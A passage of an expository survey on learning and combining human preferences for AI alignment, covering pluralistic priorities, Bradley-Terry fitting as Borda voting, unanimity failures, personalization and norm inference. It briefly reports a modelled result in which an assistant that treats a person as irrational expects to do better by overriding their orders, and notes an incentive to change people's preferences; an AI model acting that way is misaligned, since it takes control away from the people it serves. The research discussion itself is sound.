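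Researchers could also learn the model of the person from data. According to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### Priorities about a whole rule

So far, we have assumed that a person has a single utility function. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who hold several priorities about a decision rule. A decision rule is a procedure for settling every case of some kind, such as who receives a donated kidney. Each priority assigns a score to every possible rule, and weights that sum to 1 represent how much each priority matters.

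Researchers usually learn such rules by asking people to judge one case at a time. This works for a priority such as saving as many people as possible, because the right choice in one case doesn't depend on the others. It can fail for egalitarianism, proportionality or equal treatment, which concern the pattern of choices across cases.

One of Flanigan and Si's examples has two goods and two recipients. Suppose the goods are two food parcels, one on Monday and one on Thursday, and a rule gives each to Ana or Ben. The person answering the questions cares mostly about equality and a little about Ana, who is family.

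| Rule | Equality (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the person is asked who should get Monday's parcel, equality favours neither Ana nor Ben, because it supports Ana if Ben gets Thursday's parcel and Ben if Ana gets it. Only the family priority favours Ana, so the person tends to say "Ana" for Monday, and likewise for Thursday. A learner that assumes the cases are independent concludes that only family matters and gives Ana both parcels. This rule fits every answer but scores 0.10, when the best possible score is 0.95.

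More data can't correct the mistake. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels completely in every question, no method restricted to such questions can determine its weight, even if the learner knows the person might hold it. Putting more weight on equality leaves less weight for family, which makes the answers less consistent, but the learner can't distinguish this from ordinary noise.

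Priorities that only partly cancel can also mislead the learner. Suppose the person wants Ana to receive 55% of the parcels and Ben 45%, and the score falls with the squared distance from each target. If Ben gets Thursday's parcel, giving Monday's to Ana improves the score by 0.60. If Ana gets Thursday's, giving Monday's to Ben improves it by 0.40. On balance the person favours Ana for each parcel, so the learner again gives her both parcels, although one each is closest to the target. In other cases, no set of scores for individual options can reproduce the answers. Flanigan and Si suggest that this may explain some of the inconsistency in people's answers.

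The proof that priorities can vanish assumes that people give equal weight to every way the rule might treat the other cases. Someone who imagines Ben getting Thursday's parcel will say "Ana" because they want equality, and the learner would have to know what they imagined to interpret the answer. In this example, asking people to choose between complete rules, such as "one parcel each" and "both to Ana", would solve the problem. But a rule for allocating kidneys covers far too many cases for anyone to compare complete versions of it.

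### When the person can't decide

Priorities can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, so it treats indifference and conflict alike.

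There is some evidence that people experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people had each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed signs of indecision on at least one choice, and eight on two or more. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which don't always mean someone can't decide.

If a questionnaire forces an answer, an undecided person has to break the tie somehow. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates described by five features, with each priority favouring one feature. The learner assumed ordinary noisy answers. The table shows how much of the available utility the learner's final rule lost under each way of breaking ties.

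| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Largest possible loss in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that clearly favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because a rule with inaccurate weights can still produce good choices in most cases. The errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone who uses the weights to describe what the person values.

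Letting people report indecision removed the need to break ties and made learning faster. At intermediate levels of indecision, the learner's average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. It was 1.2% when people always gave a decisive answer with exactly the noise the learner expected, and 1.8% when the learner discarded the questions people couldn't decide. The total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, whereas forced answers still left an error of 0.16 after 100. Indecision is informative because it places the person near the border between the two options, as the comparisons of Kane and colleagues do. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict added almost nothing, so a single "I can't decide" button would be enough.

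The simulations' assumptions favour this approach. The simulated people reported indifference without error and never pressed the button just to save effort. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press it for that reason, and that the gain may be smaller when the learner doesn't choose its own questions. Every priority in these simulations could also be judged one case at a time, so the faster learning does not help with priorities that can't be, such as equality between Ana and Ben.

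### Where the assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as a mistake.

The process that produces a decision may reveal preferences that answers alone do not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and can call or fold. Bob has been playing confidently. If Alice wants to win money and judges her chances by the cards, she calls. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that his hand is better. Knowing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner would show what she wants. But this requires knowing what each part of the process represents, which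 is hard to determine for a human brain.

Psychological research can supply other assumptions, such as how people discount delayed rewards, but it can't establish whether impatience is one of someone's preferences or an error. People disagree about such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and research in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values.

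A designer's assumption about how irrational people are affects how often a machine will overrule them. An assistant that treats the resident's impatience as a taste brings the takeaway the resident ordered, while one that treats it as a mistake ignores the order and cooks the roast. Armstrong and Mindermann show in a simple model that a machine that treats a person as less than fully rational can expect to do better, by its own estimate of the person's reward function, if it overrides their choices.

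Flanigan and Si propose a method that would leave more of this to the person. People first state their priorities in their own words, and the learner then uses comparisons to estimate the weights. The learner also asks for the reasons behind answers, adds any new priorities that come up and reinterprets the earlier answers. People can inspect the result and correct it. Someone who says "equality matters most" has stated a priority that no number of questions about single parcels could reveal, although estimating its exact weight may require questions about whole rules. The method has not yet been tried with people, and the learner would still have to turn words into scores. For example, "save as many people as possible" could mean in most cases or without exception.

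The resident could also decide for themselves whether their impatience counts as a mistake. For instance, they might tell the assistant on Sunday to refuse takeaway orders during the week, then order one on Wednesday anyway. The assistant then has two conflicting instructions from the same person and needs an assumption from elsewhere to decide which to follow.

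## What is proved about combining many people's answers

In a dining hall, the assistant gets conflicting instructions from the diners at every meal, so someone has to decide how to weigh one diner's preferences against another's. A common choice is to serve the dinner with the highest average utility, but then the result can depend on the unit of each diner's utility scale. Doubling all of one diner's utilities doesn't change which dinner that diner likes best, but it doubles their influence on the average.

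### Direction without strength

Suppose 60 of 100 diners prefer curry to stew by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40 prefer stew by 5. Serving curry instead of stew raises the curry lovers' total utility by 60 × 1 = 60 and lowers the stew lovers' by 40 × 5 = 200, so stew gives the higher average utility. But if everyone truthfully says which dish they prefer, 60% of the answers favour curry. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers puts curry 0.41 above stew, so the assistant serves curry. It would do the same if the 40 preferred stew by 500, because their answers would not change.

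Noisy answers reveal a little about how strong people's preferences are. If the diners err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the curry lovers pick curry only 73% of the time and the stew lovers pick stew over 99% of the time, so 56% of answers favour stew. They can't reveal much more, because nobody can pick stew more than 100% of the time. If the 60 curry lovers preferred curry by 2 and the 40 stew lovers preferred stew by 50, 53% of answers would still favour curry.

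*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, no method can learn the ranking by average utility without information about who gave which answer. One argument is that we can add people who are indifferent to everything to any group, and keep the average utilities the same by making everyone else's preferences stronger. As more indifferent people are added, the answers to every question approach 50–50, whatever the averages are.

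*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this could do harm. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

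### Majorities that go in a circle

Even without differences in strength, a group's preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose three diners rank three dinners like this:

| Diner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Curry | Stew | Salad |
| Bruno | Stew | Salad | Curry |
| Chen | Salad | Curry | Stew |

Two of the three diners prefer curry to stew, two prefer stew to salad, and two prefer salad to curry. Each diner is consistent, but the group's preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, so no single utility function fits them. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three dishes the same utility and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although each actual split is two to one.

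A cycle also makes it unreliable to save questions by assuming transitivity. If the diners vote on curry against stew and then on stew against salad, the assistant infers that curry is the group's favourite. If they vote on stew against salad and then on salad against curry, it infers that stew is. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a method that breaks cycles by discarding some majority results. It proves that the method never discards a unanimous result.

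### Fitting one model is a way of voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such answers ranks the options by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

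When the model fits best, its expected number of wins for each dinner equals the number of comparisons that dinner actually won. A dinner with a higher utility has more expected wins, so ranking the dinners by utility is the same as ranking them by wins. The theorem assumes that the learner compares every pair equally often and can give each option any utility.

Suppose 60 diners rank curry first, stew second and salad third, while 40 rank stew first, salad second and curry third.

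| Dinner | Share preferring it to curry | To stew | To salad | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Stew | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The fitted model ranks stew first, although 60% of the diners like curry best. It even predicts that 58% would choose stew over curry. Stew may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on the questions, because curry wins if the assistant drops salad from the questionnaire.

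The diners can also manipulate the result. If 21 of the curry lovers falsely claim to prefer salad to stew, stew's Borda count falls to 0.595 and curry wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count, and that training on human feedback shares it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The same-distribution assumption fails for Pell Grants because opinions about them vary far more in strength than opinions about most other content.

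Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement. They tested it on a mix of comparisons, some made under instructions to prefer helpful responses and others under instructions to prefer harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method detects disagreement, but it can't recover the average utilities that the comparisons leave undetermined.

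### When the model overrules everyone

If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should place the preferred option higher. Voting theorists call this requirement Pareto optimality. The Borda count meets it, but a reward model that scores options by their features may not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this problem, which they call linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. In their setting, each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the group's ranking must also come from one set of weights.

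In the example below, two thirds of the diners value chilli and garlic at 1 per unit. The others value chilli at −1 and don't care about garlic.

| Dinner | Chilli | Garlic | Utility to two thirds | Utility to one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 6 | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Stew | 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Old soup | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| New soup | 0.999 | 0.002 | 1.001 | −0.999 |

Everyone prefers the new soup to the old one. But even if all the diners truthfully compare every pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the old soup higher, because it gives chilli a weight of about 0.18 and garlic almost none. The two dishes with the most chilli also contain garlic, and the weight on chilli accounts for most people's liking for both dishes. The old and new soups are nearly identical, so the comparison between them has too little effect on the fit to correct this.

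If all the diners had the same tastes, the model could keep increasing its weights until it predicted every answer correctly. When diners disagree, large weights raise the model's loss, because each confident prediction is badly wrong for someone. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget, with common comparisons and comparisons between very different options having the most influence over how it is used.

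Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail for a broad class of fitting methods, including the Bradley-Terry model. These methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when that ranking has no cycles and some set of weights would produce it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two.

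Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under further assumptions, a weighted sum of features respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the options in each pair are equally far apart. Majority rankings can fail to respect unanimity even with such data. Because a large group of people will rarely be unanimous, they apply the result mainly to principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each as a voter.

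Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule. Each option scores one point for every other option that it beats by majority. The rule puts the highest-scoring option first if some set of weights allows it, then fills each later place in the same way, without contradicting any unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both requirements, but because it uses only majorities and unanimous preferences, it would still choose curry when 60 people slightly prefer curry and 40 strongly prefer stew.

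### What one answer per person leaves out

Many datasets for training language models don't record who gave which answer, so the learner may know only one answer from each person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, if the learner can ask about any trade-off between features and everyone's weights on those features have the same overall size.

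With these assumptions, people's answers also show how strong their preferences are, which was missing in the curry and stew example. A diner who cares mostly about chilli will choose the dinner with more of it even when the other features are worse, so her choices across varied trade-offs show how much chilli matters to her relative to everything else. Giving everyone's weights the same overall size then makes the diners comparable, but this is a decision about fairness that their answers cannot confirm. The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features and quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

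One answer per person can't show how unequal the results would be. Suppose that in one dining hall, half the diners love chilli, half hate it, and nobody cares about garlic. In another, diners are split the same way over garlic, and nobody cares about chilli. The assistant asks whether people want a lot more chilli with slightly more garlic, and whether they want a lot more chilli with slightly less garlic.

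| Result | Hall divided over chilli | Hall divided over garlic |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to more chilli and slightly more garlic | 50% | 50% |
| "Yes" to more chilli and slightly less garlic | 50% | 50% |
| Same answer to both questions | 100% | 0% |

Suppose that half the diners in one hall love extra chilli and the other half hate it, while in a second hall nobody minds either way. The average effect of adding chilli is zero in both. If each diner answers only one question, the two halls look identical, whatever the question. Asking each diner two questions can show the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes a similar point about an indifferent population and one split between strong, opposite preferences.

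The 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues proves that two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. One question per person about whether they strongly prefer an option is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". Determining fine details of the distribution may require a huge number of people. For a statistic based on fourth powers, which depends heavily on extreme preferences, doubling the number of features multiplies the bound on the number of people by about 4 if each person answers four comparisons, but by about 16,000 if each answers two.

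### Earlier diners as background knowledge

A group's answers can also reduce the questions a newcomer must answer. The prior of 0.7 that the resident liked spice came from the neighbours. *LoRe* (2025) treats each person's reward function as a weighted mix of a few patterns that the whole population shares. It learns the patterns from earlier users, then estimates only the weights for a newcomer. With 1,000 diners, 200 dinners and three patterns, 3,600 numbers (three for each diner and three for each dinner) replace 200,000 utilities. Mathematicians call such a table of utilities low-rank.

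If every diner followed exactly one of eight known patterns, three yes/no answers could identify a diner's pattern. Diners who mix patterns need more questions, because the learner has to estimate how much of each pattern they have. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) proves a bound on the number of comparisons for one user that grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the preference model. With three patterns, the model has three dimensions, even if the dinners have hundreds of features. Jamieson and Nowak's theorem gives a similar result for error-free answers, with the patterns as the dimensions of the map.

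The savings depend on earlier people having answered many questions. According to *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the number of complete past profiles needed grows in proportion to the numbers of patterns, features and values per feature. With four patterns, 20 yes/no features and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 16,000 profiles, ignoring constants and logarithms.

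Patterns that groups share can help a system learn what a minority prefers. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, replicated an experiment on film reviews in which most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A method that learned a separate reward model for each group worked badly for the minority unless the minority made up about 20% of the population. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that when each group's preferences are a mix of the same underlying traits, the error bound for each group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. If a minority gave 500 of 10,000 answers, learning from its answers alone would make the bound about 4.5 times larger, other things being equal.

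### Diners unlike the rest

A learner needs more answers to recognise someone with a rare pattern of preferences. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a method that starts each newcomer with a mixture of patterns from earlier users, then reweights the patterns by how well they explain the newcomer's choices. The questioning method CAPE also starts from a population prior. Suppose 95% of diners like spice and 5% dislike it, with a preference of strength 2 in each case. Two answers of "mild" are enough to make it more likely that a diner dislikes spice than likes it. If only one diner in 1,000 disliked spice, it would take four.

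However, the assistant may never ask. If it asks only when its confidence is below 90%, as in the earlier example, it serves everyone spicy food, and one diner in 20 gets the wrong dinner without a chance to object. It would ask first if one answer applied to ten dinners.

People whose preferences don't fit any mixture are worse off. Suppose earlier diners either liked both heat and spice or disliked both, so every mixture gives the two the same weight. A newcomer likes heat as much as they dislike spice. Their answers about heat raise the shared weight and those about spice lower it, so the estimate settles near zero. More answers don't correct this mistake, just as they didn't when garlic was missing from the feature list.

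Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a condition for sharing to work efficiently. The users' weights must together cover every direction in the underlying reward space that could change someone's best response. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss of every learner in a broad class keeps growing at least logarithmically. The theorem covers a fixed set of users, but the condition suggests why newcomers can be hard to serve. For example, if no earlier diner cared about nuts, the assistant can't learn from their answers how to serve someone who does.

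Even when the patterns fit, individual weights may add little. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences a population shares from each person's departures from them. On recorded comparisons, the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%, and the individual part added nothing, even for users with at least 200 comparisons. Adapting to new users never did better than using the shared preferences. *PAL* (2024), which also treats people as mixtures, reports that learning diverse preferences can reduce accuracy when each person gives too few answers.

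### Averaging or keeping preferences apart

A group's preferences can also be averaged into a single CP-net, with the majority's choice in each row. The algorithm in *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* looks for one network in this way when several users contradict each other. But majorities on separate features can add up to a dinner that nobody wants. Suppose three diners have these weights:

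| Diner | Hot | Spicy | With meat | Utility of a hot, spicy dinner with meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 1 | −5 | −3 |
| Bruno | 1 | −5 | 1 | −3 |
| Chen | −5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

For each feature, two of the three people want it, so the average CP-net recommends a hot, spicy dinner with meat. But all three would prefer a cold, mild dinner without meat, which each of them values at 0.

Other methods keep several reward functions apart and decide separately how to combine them. An early example, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then uses pairwise comparisons to learn how much weight each function should get. It picks the comparisons by volume removal, the measure that can favour questions with two identical options. Peschl and colleagues prove that, for given weights, the resulting behaviour is as close as possible,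 under a standard measure of distance, to a weighted average of the experts' behaviour.

In one simulation, a robot had to reach a fire extinguisher in a room where six people were lost. The robot had a programmed reward for the extinguisher and learned from 50 demonstrations to value helping people. A program then answered the robot's comparison queries, always preferring to save more people and breaking ties in favor of more time at the extinguisher. After ten queries the robot consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it also spent nearly as much time at the extinguisher as it could while still saving everyone.

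Keeping the reward functions separate preserves the disagreement between people, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it. In MORAL, whoever answers the comparison questions determines the weight each function gets. Mukherjee and colleagues instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group, which requires the groups' reward scales to be comparable. People running a public consultation face the same choice when they turn many answers into one decision.

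## Conventions as evidence about what people want

Groups settle many matters without a vote. If a dining hall has served meatless dinners on Fridays for years, a new assistant can learn this from old menus, from what diners mean by "the usual", or from the complaints when a cook forgets. Such conventions give the assistant good first guesses about the preferences of people it has never questioned, even if some people follow the custom only out of politeness.

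### What people leave behind

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences from the way people have left their surroundings. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase.

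Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase, and would pick one at random if she didn't care about the vase. If the robot starts with even odds that she cares, seeing the vase intact after one crossing raises the probability to 0.67, and seeing it intact after five raises it to 0.97. A carpet provides no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she has walked on it.

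The general method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to what the robot sees:

P(present state | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over every past that ends in the present state.

The method assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose the better action, and looks for the preferences that, given a prior, best explain the present state. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of these preferences and its instruction.

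Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms. They compared it with following the instruction alone, penalising any change to the room, and penalising actions that make other states harder to reach.

| Situation | Instruction alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
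| Fragile toy train moving along a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery the instruction doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never had to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that used the new method saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and inferred that Alice wanted it to run. The same robot broke the vase in the last row, because Alice had no reason to go near the vase and it would have been intact whatever she wanted. When the robot considered every starting point for Alice equally likely, it avoided this vase too, because in some of her possible pasts she had walked past it.

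A robot that overestimates how long Alice has been in the room still learns what to avoid, but it can miss what she wants done, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she hardly cares about apples.

These tests gave the robot a list of features and an exact model of how the room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-made features with learned ones and simulates backwards from the observed state. In some cases, this method imitated a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

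Both methods assume that the present state reflects people's preferences, which can be wrong when people are following a custom. If every household in town puts forks to the left of the plate, the forks on the resident's table may not show whether the resident would mind having them on the right. The inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with most instructions. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her what she wants. It would then need to ask only about those conflicts.

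### Showing and teaching

A demonstration can reveal more if the person is trying to teach. In the earlier paperclip example, the person made one item of each kind to show the robot that they valued the two about equally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching.

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person takes any good path, so if the grass is allowed, they choose it half the time. A pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always chooses the grass if it is allowed. If it isn't, both stay on the pavement.

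Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that the grass is fine to one third, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the grass is fine and a literal person happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that the grass is not fine. If each robot asks whenever its confidence is below 90%, the literal robot would ask about the grass and the pedagogic robot would not.

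Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal person as a teacher is never better than treating a teacher as literal. Their proof ranks the four pairings by the payoff that the person and the robot share:

pedagogic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pedagogic robot, literal person.

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step assumes that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it.

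They also tested the robots on recorded paths that 60 people had taken through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or cost two points, and the robot had to work out which of the eight combinations was true. Some participants earned points only for their own path, while others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't trying to teach. Even with people who were, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

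One reason is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the results with real people, who must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicted people's actions better didn't improve the pedagogic robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which such a model is worse for inferring goals, because the robot starts with the wrong prior and the less accurate model happens to compensate for it.

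The pedagogic reading that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac recommend depends on a shared convention about what each move means. The literal reading is safer when there is no such convention.

### What the task requires and what partners have settled on

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, study how a learner can separate the rules of a task from a partner's conventions. They use a common definition of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, everyone who bakes in a kitchen with one oven has to use it, but if there are two equally good hooks for the oven gloves, each household settles on one, and a new cook has to learn which.

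The first experiment tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. In 23 pairs, the partners sat in separate rooms and scored a point if both chose the same good option. They had little trouble when only one option was good, but did worse on their first try when two were. After five tries, each pair moved on to a new task. Pairs did much better on their first try at the new task if the same two options were still good than if the good options had changed.

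Shih and colleagues' learner uses one neural network module for the task with everyone and a separate module for each partner. Training pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all partners. If all partners do the same thing, the average favours one action, and the learner can use that action with a new partner. If they differ, the average is spread over several actions, and the learner has to find out which one the new partner uses.

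In tests on the choice task, a block-placing task and a small version of the card game Hanabi, this method generally adapted best to new partners. The partners were all programs, though one set was based on choices recorded in the study with people. An assistant that has worked in many households could use the same comparison to skip questions that every household answered alike and ask a new resident about the gloves.

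### Rules with no obvious purpose

Some conventions are norms, meaning that people disapprove of or punish those who break them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit someone else, from "silly rules", which don't. Silly rules can still matter a great deal to the people who follow them.

The main example comes from a study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 and used nine. A machine that learned only the steps that make an arrow fly might use bright feathers. The other men mocked the one man who used them, and he didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

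Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people can learn from silly rules whether their neighbours would enforce the important ones. In their simulations, groups of 100 agents repeatedly meet in pairs. When an important rule applies, an agent gains 1 if its partner would punish violations and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members would punish them. When a silly rule applies, nothing is at stake, but agents still see whether their partners would punish a violation.

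In one simulation, 60% of members would punish violations, but members had become unsure of this. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and enforcement took little effort, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. In groups with fewer silly rules, most members left. When only 40% would punish violations, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. Silly rules were a burden only when members already knew how many others would punish violations, or when enforcement took a lot of effort. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), applies the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

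On this account, people's enforcement of a rule doesn't show that they care about what it requires. A learner that doesn't separate enforcing from caring may expect dress codes and speeding rules to vary equally between places, although important rules usually vary only for a reason. It may also treat all rules as equally important when it can't follow them all. An assistant short of time should keep nuts away from an allergic diner before it folds the napkins.

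### Inferring norms from behaviour

People rarely list their norms for a newcomer. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that infers norms from actions that seem to go against people's own interests. The learner assumes that everyone pursues their own goals but follows the same norms.

For example, suppose agents who come across ripe apples on someone else's land leave them 10% of the time if there is no norm against taking them and 90% of the time if there is. If the learner initially gives the norm a probability of 5%, seeing one agent leave the apples raises it to 32%, and seeing this three times raises it to 97%. The learner assumes that agents share the norm, so it can combine observations of three different agents instead of studying each one separately.

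Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples and clean a river. The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, five of which were real. It found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps.

Some of the false norms came from coincidences. The agents always cleaned the river before pollution passed 55%, so the learner never saw them move around above that level and concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also missed a real norm that required farmers to pay the cleaners. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so it looked as if there were no such norm.

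Learners can even create norms by watching each other. When three learners started with no norms, each tried out possible ones, and the others took this as evidence that the norms were real. They ended up agreeing on several norms, many of which served no purpose. A group of machines that learned this way could develop conventions that nobody wanted.

### Language models and unfamiliar norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply the prior over norms, since norms can be written in ordinary language. But a model's training text can't include a norm that a group adopted after the text was collected. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can pick up norms they have never encountered. A small model joined two others to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The others followed an invented norm, such as replacing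 "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, they replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning.

Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Adding a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group helped considerably, but the results varied widely between types of norm.

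Wynn and colleagues then gave the other models personal habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best generally copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and introduced norms that used up much of this space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most newcomers became much worse at both answering the questions and following the norms. Children also copy pointless actions, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that they do so less when it has drawbacks.

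Because the norms were invented, the experiment doesn't measure language models' knowledge of real communities' customs, but it does show that watching a group may not be enough to learn which of its habits matter. Wynn and colleagues propose that models should infer whether the group would have refused a message that didn't follow a particular habit. The newcomer with four supposed requirements could find out by sending four messages, each omitting a different requirement. The group would refuse only the message without the symbol.

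### Norms as a target

So far, this section has treated norms as evidence of what people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue instead that machines should aim to follow norms that people have agreed on for the machine's role. In their view, preferences come from people's values, reasons and norms, and change over time. Sometimes a person has no preference between two very different options. Maximising current preferences may also give a machine an incentive to change them.

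They point out that people who compare outputs to train language models usually judge how helpful or harmless a response is, rather than what they would want for themselves, so the training already aims at standards for the assistant's role. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets their values develop, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

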